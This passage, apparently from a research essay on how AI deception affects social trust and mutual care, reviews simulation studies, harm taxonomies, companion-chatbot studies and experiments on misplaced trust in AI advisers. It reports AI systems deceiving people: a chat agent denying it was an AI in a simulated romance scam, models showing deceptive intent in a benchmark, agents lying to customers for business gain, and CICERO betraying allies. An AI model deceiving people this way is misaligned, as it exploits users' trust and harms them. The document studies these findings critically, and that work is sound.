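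### The view that norms have always done the work

The philosopher Regina Rini gives recordings a larger role than Fallis does. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, she argues that people use recordings to correct what others say, and that the possibility of being recorded keeps speakers honest. Recordings can do this, she says, because watching one is like seeing the event oneself and does not require trusting whoever made it. Once deepfakes are common, viewers have to trust a video's maker, just as they would have to trust someone who told them about the event.

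Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, replies that viewers have always depended on other people. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on those who designed, made and maintained it, and someone who believes a news photograph relies on a profession that treats manipulation as misconduct and punishes it. Deepfakes break the rules of recording, but people already broke them by cutting videos misleadingly, changing their speed and presenting them out of context. Deepfakes make recordings less reliable by degree, and Fallis's argument shows no more than that. Habgood-Coote thinks this is not enough to support the claim that we are losing touch with a common reality.

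The history of photography supports the reply. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. In 1871 Eugène Appert pasted the heads of Paris revolutionaries onto actors to show massacres, and sold the results as prints and postcards. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes". Yet press photography became trustworthy enough for later generations to remember a golden age. Reporters had used "fake" in the 1880s as a neutral word for adding invented details to a story, but by the late 1890s they used it as an insult. Press photographers then built their own reputation by condemning manipulation in the same way, which took a change in professional norms but no machine for detecting fakes.

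I think this is a good answer to the claim that fakes must destroy trust in recordings, but it is less reassuring about fraud. A newspaper photographer had a reputation, an employer and a career to lose, whereas a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice risks none of these in the call and doesn't care about photographers' disapproval.

Part of Habgood-Coote's reply is also out of date. It points out that deepfakes in 2022 were mostly clumsy, such as a video of the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky in which his head sat off-centre on his neck, and that good ones took skill. By 2026 Ferrara was describing prompts, templates and ready-made services that had removed much of the need for skill. The historical argument still holds, because norms restrained photographers who could already fake convincingly, but it depends on somebody enforcing the norms.

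### Deceivers in a game of shared knowledge

Enforcing a norm takes effort that everyone would rather leave to others. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *The evolution of deception* by simulating a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that benefits all of them. The pot represents shared knowledge, and contributing represents sharing truthful information.

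Each game brings together five agents from a population of 100. A contributor pays 1, the pot triples, and the players share it equally. If all five contribute, each ends up 2 ahead. If one holds back, the other four contribute a total of 4, which triples to 12, and everyone receives 2.4. The player who held back ends up 2.4 ahead, while each contributor is only 1.4 ahead. Without punishment, holding back is the best choice for any player, whatever the others do.

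The simulations use nine strategies:

- *Cooperators* contribute, and also pay a tax that supports the enforcers.
- *Defectors* openly contribute nothing.
- *Deceivers* also contribute nothing of value but pass for cooperators, so ordinary punishers leave them alone.
- *Loners* stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff.
- *Pool-punishers* contribute, and pay a fixed cost in advance for punishing defectors.
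- *Peer-punishers* contribute, and pay for each defector they punish.
- *Interrogators* contribute, and pay to question others and penalize the deceivers they catch.
- *Pool hybrids* and *peer hybrids* combine interrogation with one of the two kinds of punishment.

Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, and occasionally switch strategies at random. Every simulation began with a population of defectors and ran for 100,000 games. Sarkadi and colleagues averaged the results of 1,000 simulations for each set-up. "Strong imitation" in the table means an agent always adopts the higher-earning strategy when it compares two. Contributors include the enforcers, free-riders are defectors and deceivers, and the remaining agents are loners.

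| Set-up | Contributors, strong imitation | Free-riders, strong imitation | Contributors, weaker imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deceivers, both kinds of punisher | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Deceivers, both kinds of punisher | 19.5% | 61.8% | 19.3% |
| Deceivers, pool-punishers and separate interrogators | 18.7% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| Deceivers, peer-punishers and separate interrogators | 20.3% | 59.9% | 20.2% |
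| Deceivers, pool hybrids | 13.4% | 60.2% | 13.9% |
| Deceivers, peer hybrids | 77.0% | 15.9% | 27.8% |

Without deceivers, peer-punishers took over almost the whole population. When agents could deceive, contributions collapsed, open defection grew to about 32% of the population, and deception grew to about 29%. Deceivers probably displaced the peer-punishers because they kept what they would have contributed, which left too few punishers to deter anyone. This loss of enforcement is the clearest way that individual deceptions become a social harm in the simulations.

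Only the peer hybrids restored cooperation, and only when imitation was strong and deceivers were not extremely skilled at communicating. Pool hybrids began to help only when the penalty for deception exceeded 800, a thousand times the usual setting of 0.8. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that societies should prefer decentralized checking, and give the example of Silk Road, an illegal online market where users reviewed sellers publicly and earned rewards for exposing bad ones. I am cautious about that advice because the "centralized" institution in the simulations is a group of players who each give up a fixed amount of payoff, which is much simpler than a court or a press regulator.

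The simulations also show less about trust than they seem to. Sarkadi and colleagues set trust equal to the share of the population that is not openly defecting, and higher trust makes deceiving easier. Deceivers therefore count towards trust, so a population made up entirely of deceivers would have the maximum level. The table shows a collapse in contributions to shared knowledge, not in people's belief in one another.

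The simulations also cannot show a loss of care, because the agents pursue only their own payoffs and have no concern for fairness or reciprocity. The game has no equivalent of the value *v* that the woman placed on helping a stranger. Sarkadi and colleagues present the work as a proof of principle and leave future research to fit the model to data on how often people lie.

### Honest machines and investigating machines

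Later models cover hybrid societies, in which humans and machines interact. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) summarizes a 2024 finding by Sarkadi that cooperation in these societies recovers lastingly only if agents allow for possible deception when they decide how far to trust a stranger. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to protect social trust, because the remedy for deception is to trust strangers less by default. Whether this counts as harm depends, as before, on how many of the strangers deserve to be trusted.

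Song and colleagues then ask whether adding honest AI agents to a population would reduce deception. Their 900 simulated agents can deceive, tell the truth, or investigate, which means telling the truth and also giving up some payoff to check what others say. In the main simulations, a deceiver who meets a truth-teller gains a payoff of 0.1 and the truth-teller loses 0.1. An investigator likewise gains 0.15 from a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 from an investigator, who has given up payoff for a check that found no deception.

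The result is a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. Investigators drive out deceivers, truth-tellers replace investigators because they don't spend resources on checking, and deceivers return to exploit the truth-tellers. If people behaved like this, deception would keep coming back because a long period of honesty makes vigilance seem wasteful.

AI agents enter the model as agents that never change strategy. Adding ones that always told the truth *increased* deception among the rest over a broad range, because they gave deceivers a steady supply of honest partners who never hit back. Adding committed investigators reduced deception and made truth-telling more common. In both cases the effect was strongest at a particular share of AI agents, which depended on who could interact with whom:

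| Network | Highest share of deceivers, with committed truth-tellers | Highest share of truth-tellers, with committed investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid, four neighbours each | 85.1% (at 13% AI agents) | 66.0% (at 29%) |
| A few highly connected hubs | 88.8% (at 2%) | 74.1% (at 1%) |
| Everyone connected to everyone | 70.0% (at 30%) | 80.0% (at 20%) |

The shares of deceivers and truth-tellers exclude the AI agents. The hub network probably reacts to so few AI agents partly because each agent's payoff is the sum over all its partners, so well-connected agents can earn or lose far more than others.

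Song and colleagues also report that an "exposure penalty" for deceivers changed the cycle without ending it. This is poor evidence about punishing liars, because in their formula a higher penalty reduces what a deceiver loses to an investigator whenever deceiving costs more than investigating, as it does in these runs. Setting the penalty to 0.4 cuts that loss from 0.15 to 0.09.

The distinction between telling the truth and checking claims is useful, but the percentages describe agents with invented payoffs and do not estimate rates in any real society. Investigators in the model never make mistakes. Payoffs measure only an agent's advantage over its partner, so two truth-tellers who meet score zero, as two deceivers do, and honesty brings no shared benefit. That choice favours deception from the start, since Sarkadi and Lewis found in 2024 that deception is stable when agents want to outdo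 one another but not when they care only about their own payoffs.

The agents also cannot choose their partners. In real life, a woman cheated by a stranger can refuse to deal with him again, ask a friend about the next stranger, or deal only with people she knows. These choices would protect her and might leave deceivers with fewer victims, but dealing only with people she knows would also leave honest strangers without her help.

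## How the harms are identified and measured

Researchers invented the payoffs of these simulated agents, so they need measurements to learn how AI deception affects real people. They have to decide which harms to look for and how to detect each one, and they can easily miss harms that nobody thought to list.

### Lists of harms

Park and colleagues sort the risks of AI deception into malicious use, loss of control over AI systems, and "structural effects", meaning gradual changes in society. They describe four structural effects:

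- False beliefs may persist. People may not bother to check a sycophantic answer that pleases them, and models that repeat popular misconceptions may entrench them.
- Politics may become more polarized, because models tend to give left-wing answers to left-wing prompts and right-wing answers to right-wing ones.
- People may hand over too many decisions. In one experiment, people deferred to a confident but unreliable chess adviser even though they also had advice from a reliable one.
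- Business and politics may become more deceptive if leaders take strategic advice from successors to CICERO, the *Diplomacy* program that betrayed its allies.

The last effect is the closest to a change in how people treat one another, but it concerns deception rather than help.

The 2025 survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues sorts the risks into five levels by how long people interact with the system and how many people it affects. At the first level, a user forms a false belief or trusts the system too much. At the second, long use leads to lasting misconceptions or dependence. The third covers damage in specialized work, such as falsified expense reports. The fourth is institutional erosion, in which convincing falsehoods accumulate until science and government lose credibility. At the fifth, systems hide their abilities from the people who oversee them.

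The survey describes two ways institutions can erode. AI systems can fabricate research papers, including data and microscope images, that pass peer review. Regulators can also face so many ambiguous cases that enforcement becomes slow and inconsistent, which would give people good reason to lose trust in them.

In *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact assessed 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. It judged that 94 of them gave a substantially false picture, but only 46 had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harm. At least 48 of the misleading items therefore had little or no such potential, so counting fakes overstates the number of harmful ones.

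The potential harms fall into eight fields:

- social unrest and vigilante violence
- abuse serious enough to affect someone's health or behaviour
- financial loss
- damage to health
- people's dealings with the police and courts
- attitudes to climate change that affect policy
- belief in dangerous conspiracy theories
- other social and political attitudes that influence events

Some loss of institutional trust would fall under dealings with the police and courts, and a loss of social trust probably under the last field. Full Fact also concludes that more than four in five of the items gave the public further reason to distrust information. That is a judgement about the items, and nobody measured whether public trust changed. The sample was a snapshot, so the proportions may not hold for AI misinformation in general.

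None of these three lists includes a decline in reciprocity or mutual care between people. Chen, Fang and colleagues mention reciprocity, but only as something an AI companion may falsely imply it feels. One likely reason for the gap is that the lists mostly follow what happens to people who believe a falsehood, rather than to people like the grandson who spent the night at the roadside, who had not believed one.

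Researchers who study companion chatbots come closer, as Ifländer and colleagues did when they included harm to third parties. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) link features of companion systems to eleven kinds of harm. One is a decline in the "depth, mutuality, or meaningfulness" of a person's bonds with other humans. Another is a loss of time, money and attention, which could include time spent looking after a machine. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the chatbot if the user could no longer talk to it, and who had not talked to it for about a day since having that thought.

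Knox and colleagues describe many of the causal links they draw as speculative and offer them as hypotheses to test. Their list also covers people's existing relationships more fully than help between strangers. A driver who has heard too many stories about fraud may no longer stop for someone waving at the roadside. That driver has lost no friend and believes no particular lie, so neither kind of list would lead a researcher to look for this change in behavior.

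### Tests of AI systems

Researchers can test an AI system much more easily than a society because they can repeat the same conversation many times. *OpenDeception* provides 50 scenarios drawn from real cases of deception and two models that assess the conversations. IntentNet infers from the AI system's reasoning whether the system intends to deceive, and TrustNet estimates how susceptible the user is to deception.

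Recordings of dangerous conversations are scarce, so TrustNet's developers had language models play out the dialogues, each with a role and a goal. They considered numerical ratings of the user's trust in each conversation unreliable, so they trained TrustNet on pairs of responses that differed in controlled ways. They tested eleven language models and three reasoning models, and in most of them more than 90% of the goal-driven conversations showed deceptive intent. More capable models showed higher risk.

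The 90% figure comes from systems that had been given goals in scenarios about deception, so it is not the rate at which chatbots deceive people in ordinary use. It also depends on IntentNet interpreting a model's written reasoning correctly, and that reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. TrustNet is more unusual because it takes into account that a lie does little damage if nobody believes it. But it was trained on simulated conversations, and it estimates a user's trust in the AI system, not in other people.

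*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, two companion services. It excluded chats that consisted only of role-played stories. Its taxonomy separates 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot judge one's feelings, from 35 relational harms, such as isolation. Separating the two avoids assuming that anyone attached to a chatbot must be suffering for it.

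At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the chats, but relational harm appeared in only 10.5% (12 chats). Most of the harm was either hurt to the user's feelings or dependence on the chatbot. The only harm to the user's wider social life was one divorce. The annotators found no cases of isolation, social exclusion or damage to a user's social network.

This is weak evidence that such harms are rare. The annotators could see only what users typed, and a user who has stopped calling her sister may never mention it. Many of the chat histories also covered too little time to show a friendship fading. Among the 63 participants whose records had usable dates, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less.

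Some of the harms the annotators counted could have been good for someone else. One woman felt bad after a conversation made her realize that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests. The annotators counted her feelings as a harm, which is reasonable enough for a taxonomy centred on the user, but her boyfriend may have been better off. Another user told her chatbot that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. Her guilt is closer to the misplaced care of the woman who stayed in to comfort a chatbot.

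Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect the 14 behaviours automatically. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that show the behaviour) with recall (the share of real cases that the detector flags). For 12 of the behaviours, at least one detector met their standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. The detectors missed every case of the other two. One of these, saying that talking to the AI reduces one's need for other people, is the behaviour most directly relevant to mutual care, and it occurred only five times.

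The scores would probably be lower in ordinary use. In the tests, one message in five showed the behaviour in question, which is far more than in real chats. Consider the most widespread behaviour, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. The best detector for it found 79% of the real cases, and 63% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 12% of the other messages. In the full collection, only about 36 user messages in every 1,000 showed this behaviour. At the same error rates, the detector would find 28 of them and raise about 114 false alarms, so only one flag in five would be correct. (The true figure might be better, because the researchers deliberately made half of the negative examples difficult.)

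### Why a system's score is not a measure of social harm

Even a perfect deception detector would not measure how conversations with AI affect society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources. It follows a taxonomy that separates properties of a model, such as stereotypes in its output, from effects on people and society, which depend on how the model is deployed. The review covers only the first group, because developers can often assess a model's own properties without knowing how people will use it. It therefore excludes tests of trust, which the taxonomy puts in the second group.

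How widely a system is used can matter more than its rate of deception. Suppose one chatbot deceives users in 20% of its 10,000 conversations a day, while another deceives them in 1% of its 50 million. The first produces 2,000 deceptive conversations a day and the second 500,000. The second might still do less harm if its deceptions were trivial or few users believed them. Measuring the harm would require knowing how many people believed the falsehoods, what they did as a result, and who else was affected.

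A test of whether a chatbot deceives its user would miss some harms. A chatbot that is perfectly honest with its user can still write a swindler's messages, and an honest AI companion can still take the place of friends. Test results are useful as a warning about which harms to look for, but they don't show how many people will be harmed.

### Asking people whom they trust

Some questionnaires measure trust in AI itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed one from surveys in China and the United States, with 1,546 respondents in the first stage and 1,426 in the second. It separately measures emotional trust, trust in the system's competence, belief in its benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Combined with separate evidence about how trustworthy a system is, these measures can help to detect misplaced trust, for example when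 people believe that a system means well by them although its maker trained it to keep them talking. The scale doesn't measure social trust, and someone could score highly because they have stopped trusting other people and now confide only in a chatbot.

For social trust, large surveys have long asked whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. The question is short and has stayed nearly the same for decades, so researchers can compare countries and years. But "most people" may mean the neighbours to one respondent and foreigners to another. Being careful is also not quite the opposite of trusting, since the woman whose grandson's voice was cloned could sensibly do both. (Online surveys have a newer problem, which is that an AI program may have written some of the answers.)

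A trust game measures what people do with money. Suppose the first player has $10 and sends $6 to the second player, and the experimenter triples it to $18. If the second player returns $9, the first ends up with $13 and the second keeps $9. Sending money is risky, so the amount sent partly reflects how much the first player expects back. It also reflects their attitude to risk and their willingness to give a stranger money without getting any back. Experimenters can check for that willingness with a second game in which the receiver can't return anything.

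The second player already knows what the first has done and has nothing at risk, so fear of being cheated can't explain a low return. The game can therefore help separate reciprocity from trust, but researchers need to measure the share returned rather than the dollar amount. If nervous first players send only $2, which becomes $6, second players who still return half will give back $3 instead of $9. Reciprocity would seem to have fallen if measured in dollars, although the second players are as willing to give back as before.

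The game leaves out most of mutual care, because neither player has a need, such as illness, loneliness or lack of sleep, for the other to notice.

### Returned wallets and other measures of care

Wallet experiments test whether people will go to some trouble for a stranger. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, museums, post offices, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case containing business cards, a shopping list and a key, and some also held the equivalent of $13.45. A research assistant gave the wallet to an employee at the counter, claimed to have found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The researchers then recorded whether anyone e-mailed the owner within 100 days.

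People reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the reporting rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Security cameras and bystanders made no meaningful difference to this pattern, so fear of punishment didn't seem to explain it. People generally returned the cash too, since the wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98% of the money.

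The key makes the experiment useful for studying care because it is valuable only to the owner, so it gives people who care about the owner a reason to return the wallet without making the wallet more tempting to keep. In the same three countries, people were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money and a key than one with money alone, a difference Cohn and colleagues attribute to altruism. They explain the effect of the money mainly by people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves, because survey respondents said that keeping a wallet felt more like stealing when it held more money, while adding a key did not reliably strengthen that feeling.

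The experiment also compared what people expect of others with what others do, which few studies do. The researchers asked 299 people to predict how many wallets Americans would return. On average, they predicted a return rate of 73% for wallets with no money and 55% for wallets with $94.15, but the actual rate was higher for the wallets with $94.15. Academic economists also failed to predict this increase. People can therefore be badly wrong about how honest strangers are, so a survey could record a fall in social trust even if strangers behaved just as they had before.

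The wallet test has several limits as a measure of care. The people who received the wallets worked at a counter, and some may have treated lost property as part of the job. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests that the research assistant's apparent honesty may have encouraged them to be honest. The employees also had to send only one e-mail, a small favour compared with sitting beside a sick neighbour. If AI fraud made people nervous about writing to unknown addresses, fewer wallets would come back even if people cared about the owners as much as before.

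Donations and volunteering involve larger sacrifices. Donations are easy to count, but they can fall because people care less, suspect that appeals are fake, or have less money. An experimenter can try to separate the first two causes by guaranteeing a charity's honesty to some of the people asked to donate. If giving recovers, suspicion was probably the main reason for the fall. Volunteering also depends on free time, so it may drop when people work longer hours. Official figures on volunteers can also miss informal help, such as checking on a neighbour whose curtains are still drawn at noon.

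Researchers can study quarrels by asking people how willing they are to apologize or make the first move towards peace. This comes close to measuring reciprocity within a relationship, but it usually records only what people intend to do. Someone who says he will call his sister may not call, or may call and continue the argument. Asking the sister a week later whether they had spoken and whether it had helped would be a much better test.

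These measures mostly leave out support for people who look after others. People in a town could donate generously and return every lost wallet while a woman nursing her father never gets a free afternoon. To detect that, researchers would have to ask carers repeatedly over time how much help they get.

### When a fall in trust is a harm

Even an accurate measure of trust doesn't show whether a fall in trust is bad. Suppose a reader sees 100 true news items and 100 false ones, and accepts 80 of the true and 40 of the false. After a warning about AI fakes, the reader accepts 60 of the true and 20 of the false. Overall acceptance has fallen from 60% to 40%, but discernment, the share of true items accepted minus the share of false items accepted, is still 40 percentage points.

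The warning has made the reader more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. Before the warning, they rejected 20 true items and believed 40 false ones. Now they reject 40 true items and believe 20 false ones, which is still 60 mistakes in total.

The same fall in acceptance could have gone with much better or much worse judgement:

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | Overall acceptance | Discernment |
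|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80 | 40 | 60% | 40 points |
| More suspicious of everything | 60 | 20 | 40% | 40 points |
| Rejects only more false items | 80 | 0 | 40% | 80 points |
| Rejects only more true items | 40 | 40 | 40% | 0 points |

A study that reported only overall acceptance would find the same loss of trust in the last three rows, even though the reader who now rejects every false item is better off and the one who now rejects half of the true items they used to accept is worse off.

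It is harder to judge whether a reader who became more suspicious of everything is worse off, because that depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the woman who valued helping a real person at 50 and would lose 200 to a fraud receives 100 genuine pleas for help and 100 fakes. Her extra suspicion means she helps 20 fewer real people, a loss of 1,000, but she also avoids 20 frauds that would have lost her 4,000, so she is 3,000 better off overall.

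Now suppose that 900 of 1,000 pleas are genuine. At the same rates of acceptance, she helps 540 people instead of 720 and falls for 20 frauds instead of 40. The lost help comes to 180 × 50 = 9,000 and the avoided fraud losses to 20 × 200 = 4,000, so the warning does more harm than good. Her discernment is the same in both cases. Experiments often show people equal numbers of true and false items. This makes discernment easier to measure, but it can make general suspicion look wiser than it would be where most things are true.

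The same reasoning applies to social trust. If trust falls while strangers return as many lost wallets as before, the new distrust is probably mistaken, and much of the harm falls on honest people.

### Attributing a social change to AI

Suppose the share of people in a region who say that most people can be trusted falls from 50% to 44% in the three years after fraud with cloned voices becomes common there. The 50% is a *baseline*, and without it nobody would know that trust had fallen. Earlier figures would help too, because trust may have been falling before the fraud began.

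Researchers also need a *comparison group*. If trust fell from 49% to 45% in a similar region with little AI fraud, then four of the six points might have been lost anyway, perhaps because of a recession. AI fraud might explain the other two, provided that the regions would otherwise have changed in the same way. Comparing individuals is riskier because lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot. A researcher who found that chatbot users had fewer friends could easily mistake a cause of chatbot use for an effect of it.

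Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing people's lives with how they would have gone in either of two alternatives, one without the AI companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. Suppose a study gives some people a companion that says it misses them, others a companion that is honest about what it is, and others no companion. The difference between the first two groups shows what the deception adds, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of a companion that doesn't deceive. If a study compared only users with non-users, researchers could attribute harm to deception when it came from people using the companion in place of human contact.

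Researchers also need a *measure of exposure*, which is hard to get when people don't know they are dealing with AI. Someone who has spent an hour writing to an undisclosed chatbot may sincerely tell a survey that they have never used one. Such mistakes make effects look smaller. If exposure lowers trust by four points, but half of the supposedly unexposed group was also exposed, that group's average trust will fall by two points, and the study will find a difference of only two. Company records can be more accurate than memory, but they contain private conversations and don't show what fakes people encountered elsewhere.

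News about fakes can make people suspicious even if they have never seen one. An experiment that shows fakes to one group and not another can measure the direct effect of seeing them, but it will miss any loss of trust that has already reached both groups. Researchers could instead randomly assign whole towns or schools, and also measure how people there treat neighbours who took no part.

Finally, the study has to allow *enough time*. Suspicion measured ten minutes into an experiment may be gone within a week, while a daughter who visits her father a little less each month may take years to grow distant from him. The effects may also stay hidden until somebody needs help. A study that followed the grandmother for a month after the fraud would have recorded her distrust but ended before her grandson's car broke down.

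## Experiments in which people trust a deceptive AI

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the researchers decide who meets a deceptive AI and know what it told each participant. Recent experiments have compared how much people trust a machine and a person, and how much they trust wrong and right answers.

### A week of messages from a person and a machine

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the early part of a romance-baiting scam, in which a fraudster spends weeks winning someone's trust by text message before steering them towards a fake investment. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would each chat with two people for seven days. One of the two was an AI agent, which denied being an AI if asked. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

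The volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day writing to each partner. Both partners followed the same general plan for building trust, taken from real scam playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic. Because the human partners were also insincere, the experiment compares a deceptive machine with a deceptive person.

At the end of the week, the volunteers rated each partner on three established questionnaires, which covered emotional trust and belief in the partner's reliability, trust in someone met online, and how connected the volunteer had felt during the conversations. The AI scored higher on the combined measure (*p* = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would arise less than one time in a hundred if there were no real difference). It also scored higher on emotional trust (*p* = 0.004) and connection (*p* = 0.020). Its leads on reliability (*p* = 0.076) and online trust (*p* =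 0.085) were less certain.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four), a difference of only about six people. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle app from the human, so some volunteers may just have preferred the productivity app.

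Gressel and colleagues don't report how many volunteers suspected an AI during the week. Some had brief doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided the partner was human. One asked directly and believed the denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing.

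Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, because people who learn the truth reinterpret oddities they had explained away. The AI had made obvious slips, such as forgetting a volunteer's name, and people had accepted its excuses. But the volunteers also had an easier question to answer by then, since choosing which of two partners is a machine is much simpler than wondering unprompted whether a friendly stranger is one.

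Volunteers described the AI as a good listener and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. That imbalance makes the result harder to interpret, because more contact may build trust whatever the partner is like. The human partners had only six hours of training and were doing the job as part of their regular work, so practised fraudsters might have done better. And because every volunteer believed that both partners were human, the experiment can't show how much of their trust depended on that belief.

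### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually know that it is a machine, but they can still believe a false answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed each of 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were correct and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and an AI had written explanations to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

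People based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation. In these ratings, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, so with persuasive wording, people trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones. But this comparison overstates how gullible people were, because anyone who spotted an error would probably say they had used prior knowledge. In ratings based on prior knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. Across all ratings, trust was roughly 0.4 points higher for correct answers, so people noticed some of the errors, but not many.

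How much they noticed depended on the question:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, all subjects | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

On questions about business and medicine, people trusted the wrong answers more than the correct ones. They also trusted the wrong answers slightly more on the hardest questions. Most people know little that would help them check answers to such questions.

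Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than correct ones. Those aged 65 and over trusted them 1.07 points less, but this group was small. The gap was 0.19 points for people with some college education or less, and nearly 0.6 for those with a bachelor's or master's degree.

Fan and colleagues also describe people who already trusted AI strongly as especially vulnerable, because they gave wrong answers higher trust ratings than other participants did (4.61 on average). But they also trusted correct answers more (5.78), and their trust dropped more than any other group's when the answer was wrong, so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

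Repeated exposure made little difference to trust, which fell on average from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end, even though three quarters of the answers were wrong. It fell much further, to about 2, after a participant had "detected" ten wrong answers in a row. But Fan and colleagues counted an answer as detected whenever the participant rated it 3 or less, so anyone with a run of ten was already very suspicious, which makes the figure less informative than it looks.

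### Finding out that the AI was wrong

Fan and colleagues don't say whether they told participants which answers were wrong. If they didn't, that may be why trust fell so slowly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such feedback. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The adviser was right in all of the first four conversations for some people and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

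| Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Switched, after four right answers | Switched, after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

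Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, many people resisted, and when they also had good reason to be confident, about four in five kept their correct answer.

People without feedback often rejected the AI's false claims. In the early conversations of the experiment that used confident answers, the AI changed people's minds 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But rejecting a false claim didn't lead them to distrust the AI, so someone could catch a chatbot in several falsehoods and still believe the next one.

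Even feedback left people unsure whether the AI was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them. Participants who had learned that the AI was wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them followed its advice on the final question. They thought it about as likely that the AI was making honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that AI agents sometimes make false claims to simulated customers when a business stands to gain, even without any instruction to lie. A customer who takes such a claim for an honest mistake may ask the same agent again instead of checking elsewhere.

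In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the AI with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for assigned answers. In the first conversation, the AI won over 83% of the people who had disagreed with it, and the human advisers won over 50%. Nobody had told the participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI identified it correctly afterwards. An AI can therefore win misplaced trust without passing for human. (The human advisers were at a disadvantage, since many had to defend claims about physics that they didn't understand.)

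Another way to help people resist is to show them the case against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked five groups of 25 people to judge an AI's answers to eight difficult exam problems, half of which it had got wrong. Each correct judgement earned 25 cents. The last column gives each group's discernment:

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment |
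|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| A summary of the AI's written reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The AI's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their own figures show that people who saw the full reasoning did just as well. People who saw the two-sided explanation did accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters more when a wrong answer would do more harm. They still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and the differences between groups are uncertain because the groups were so small.

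When an AI is right, resisting its advice can leave people with the wrong answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only about half the time, and those with experience of AI switched slightly less often than those without.

### Why cheap signals win trust

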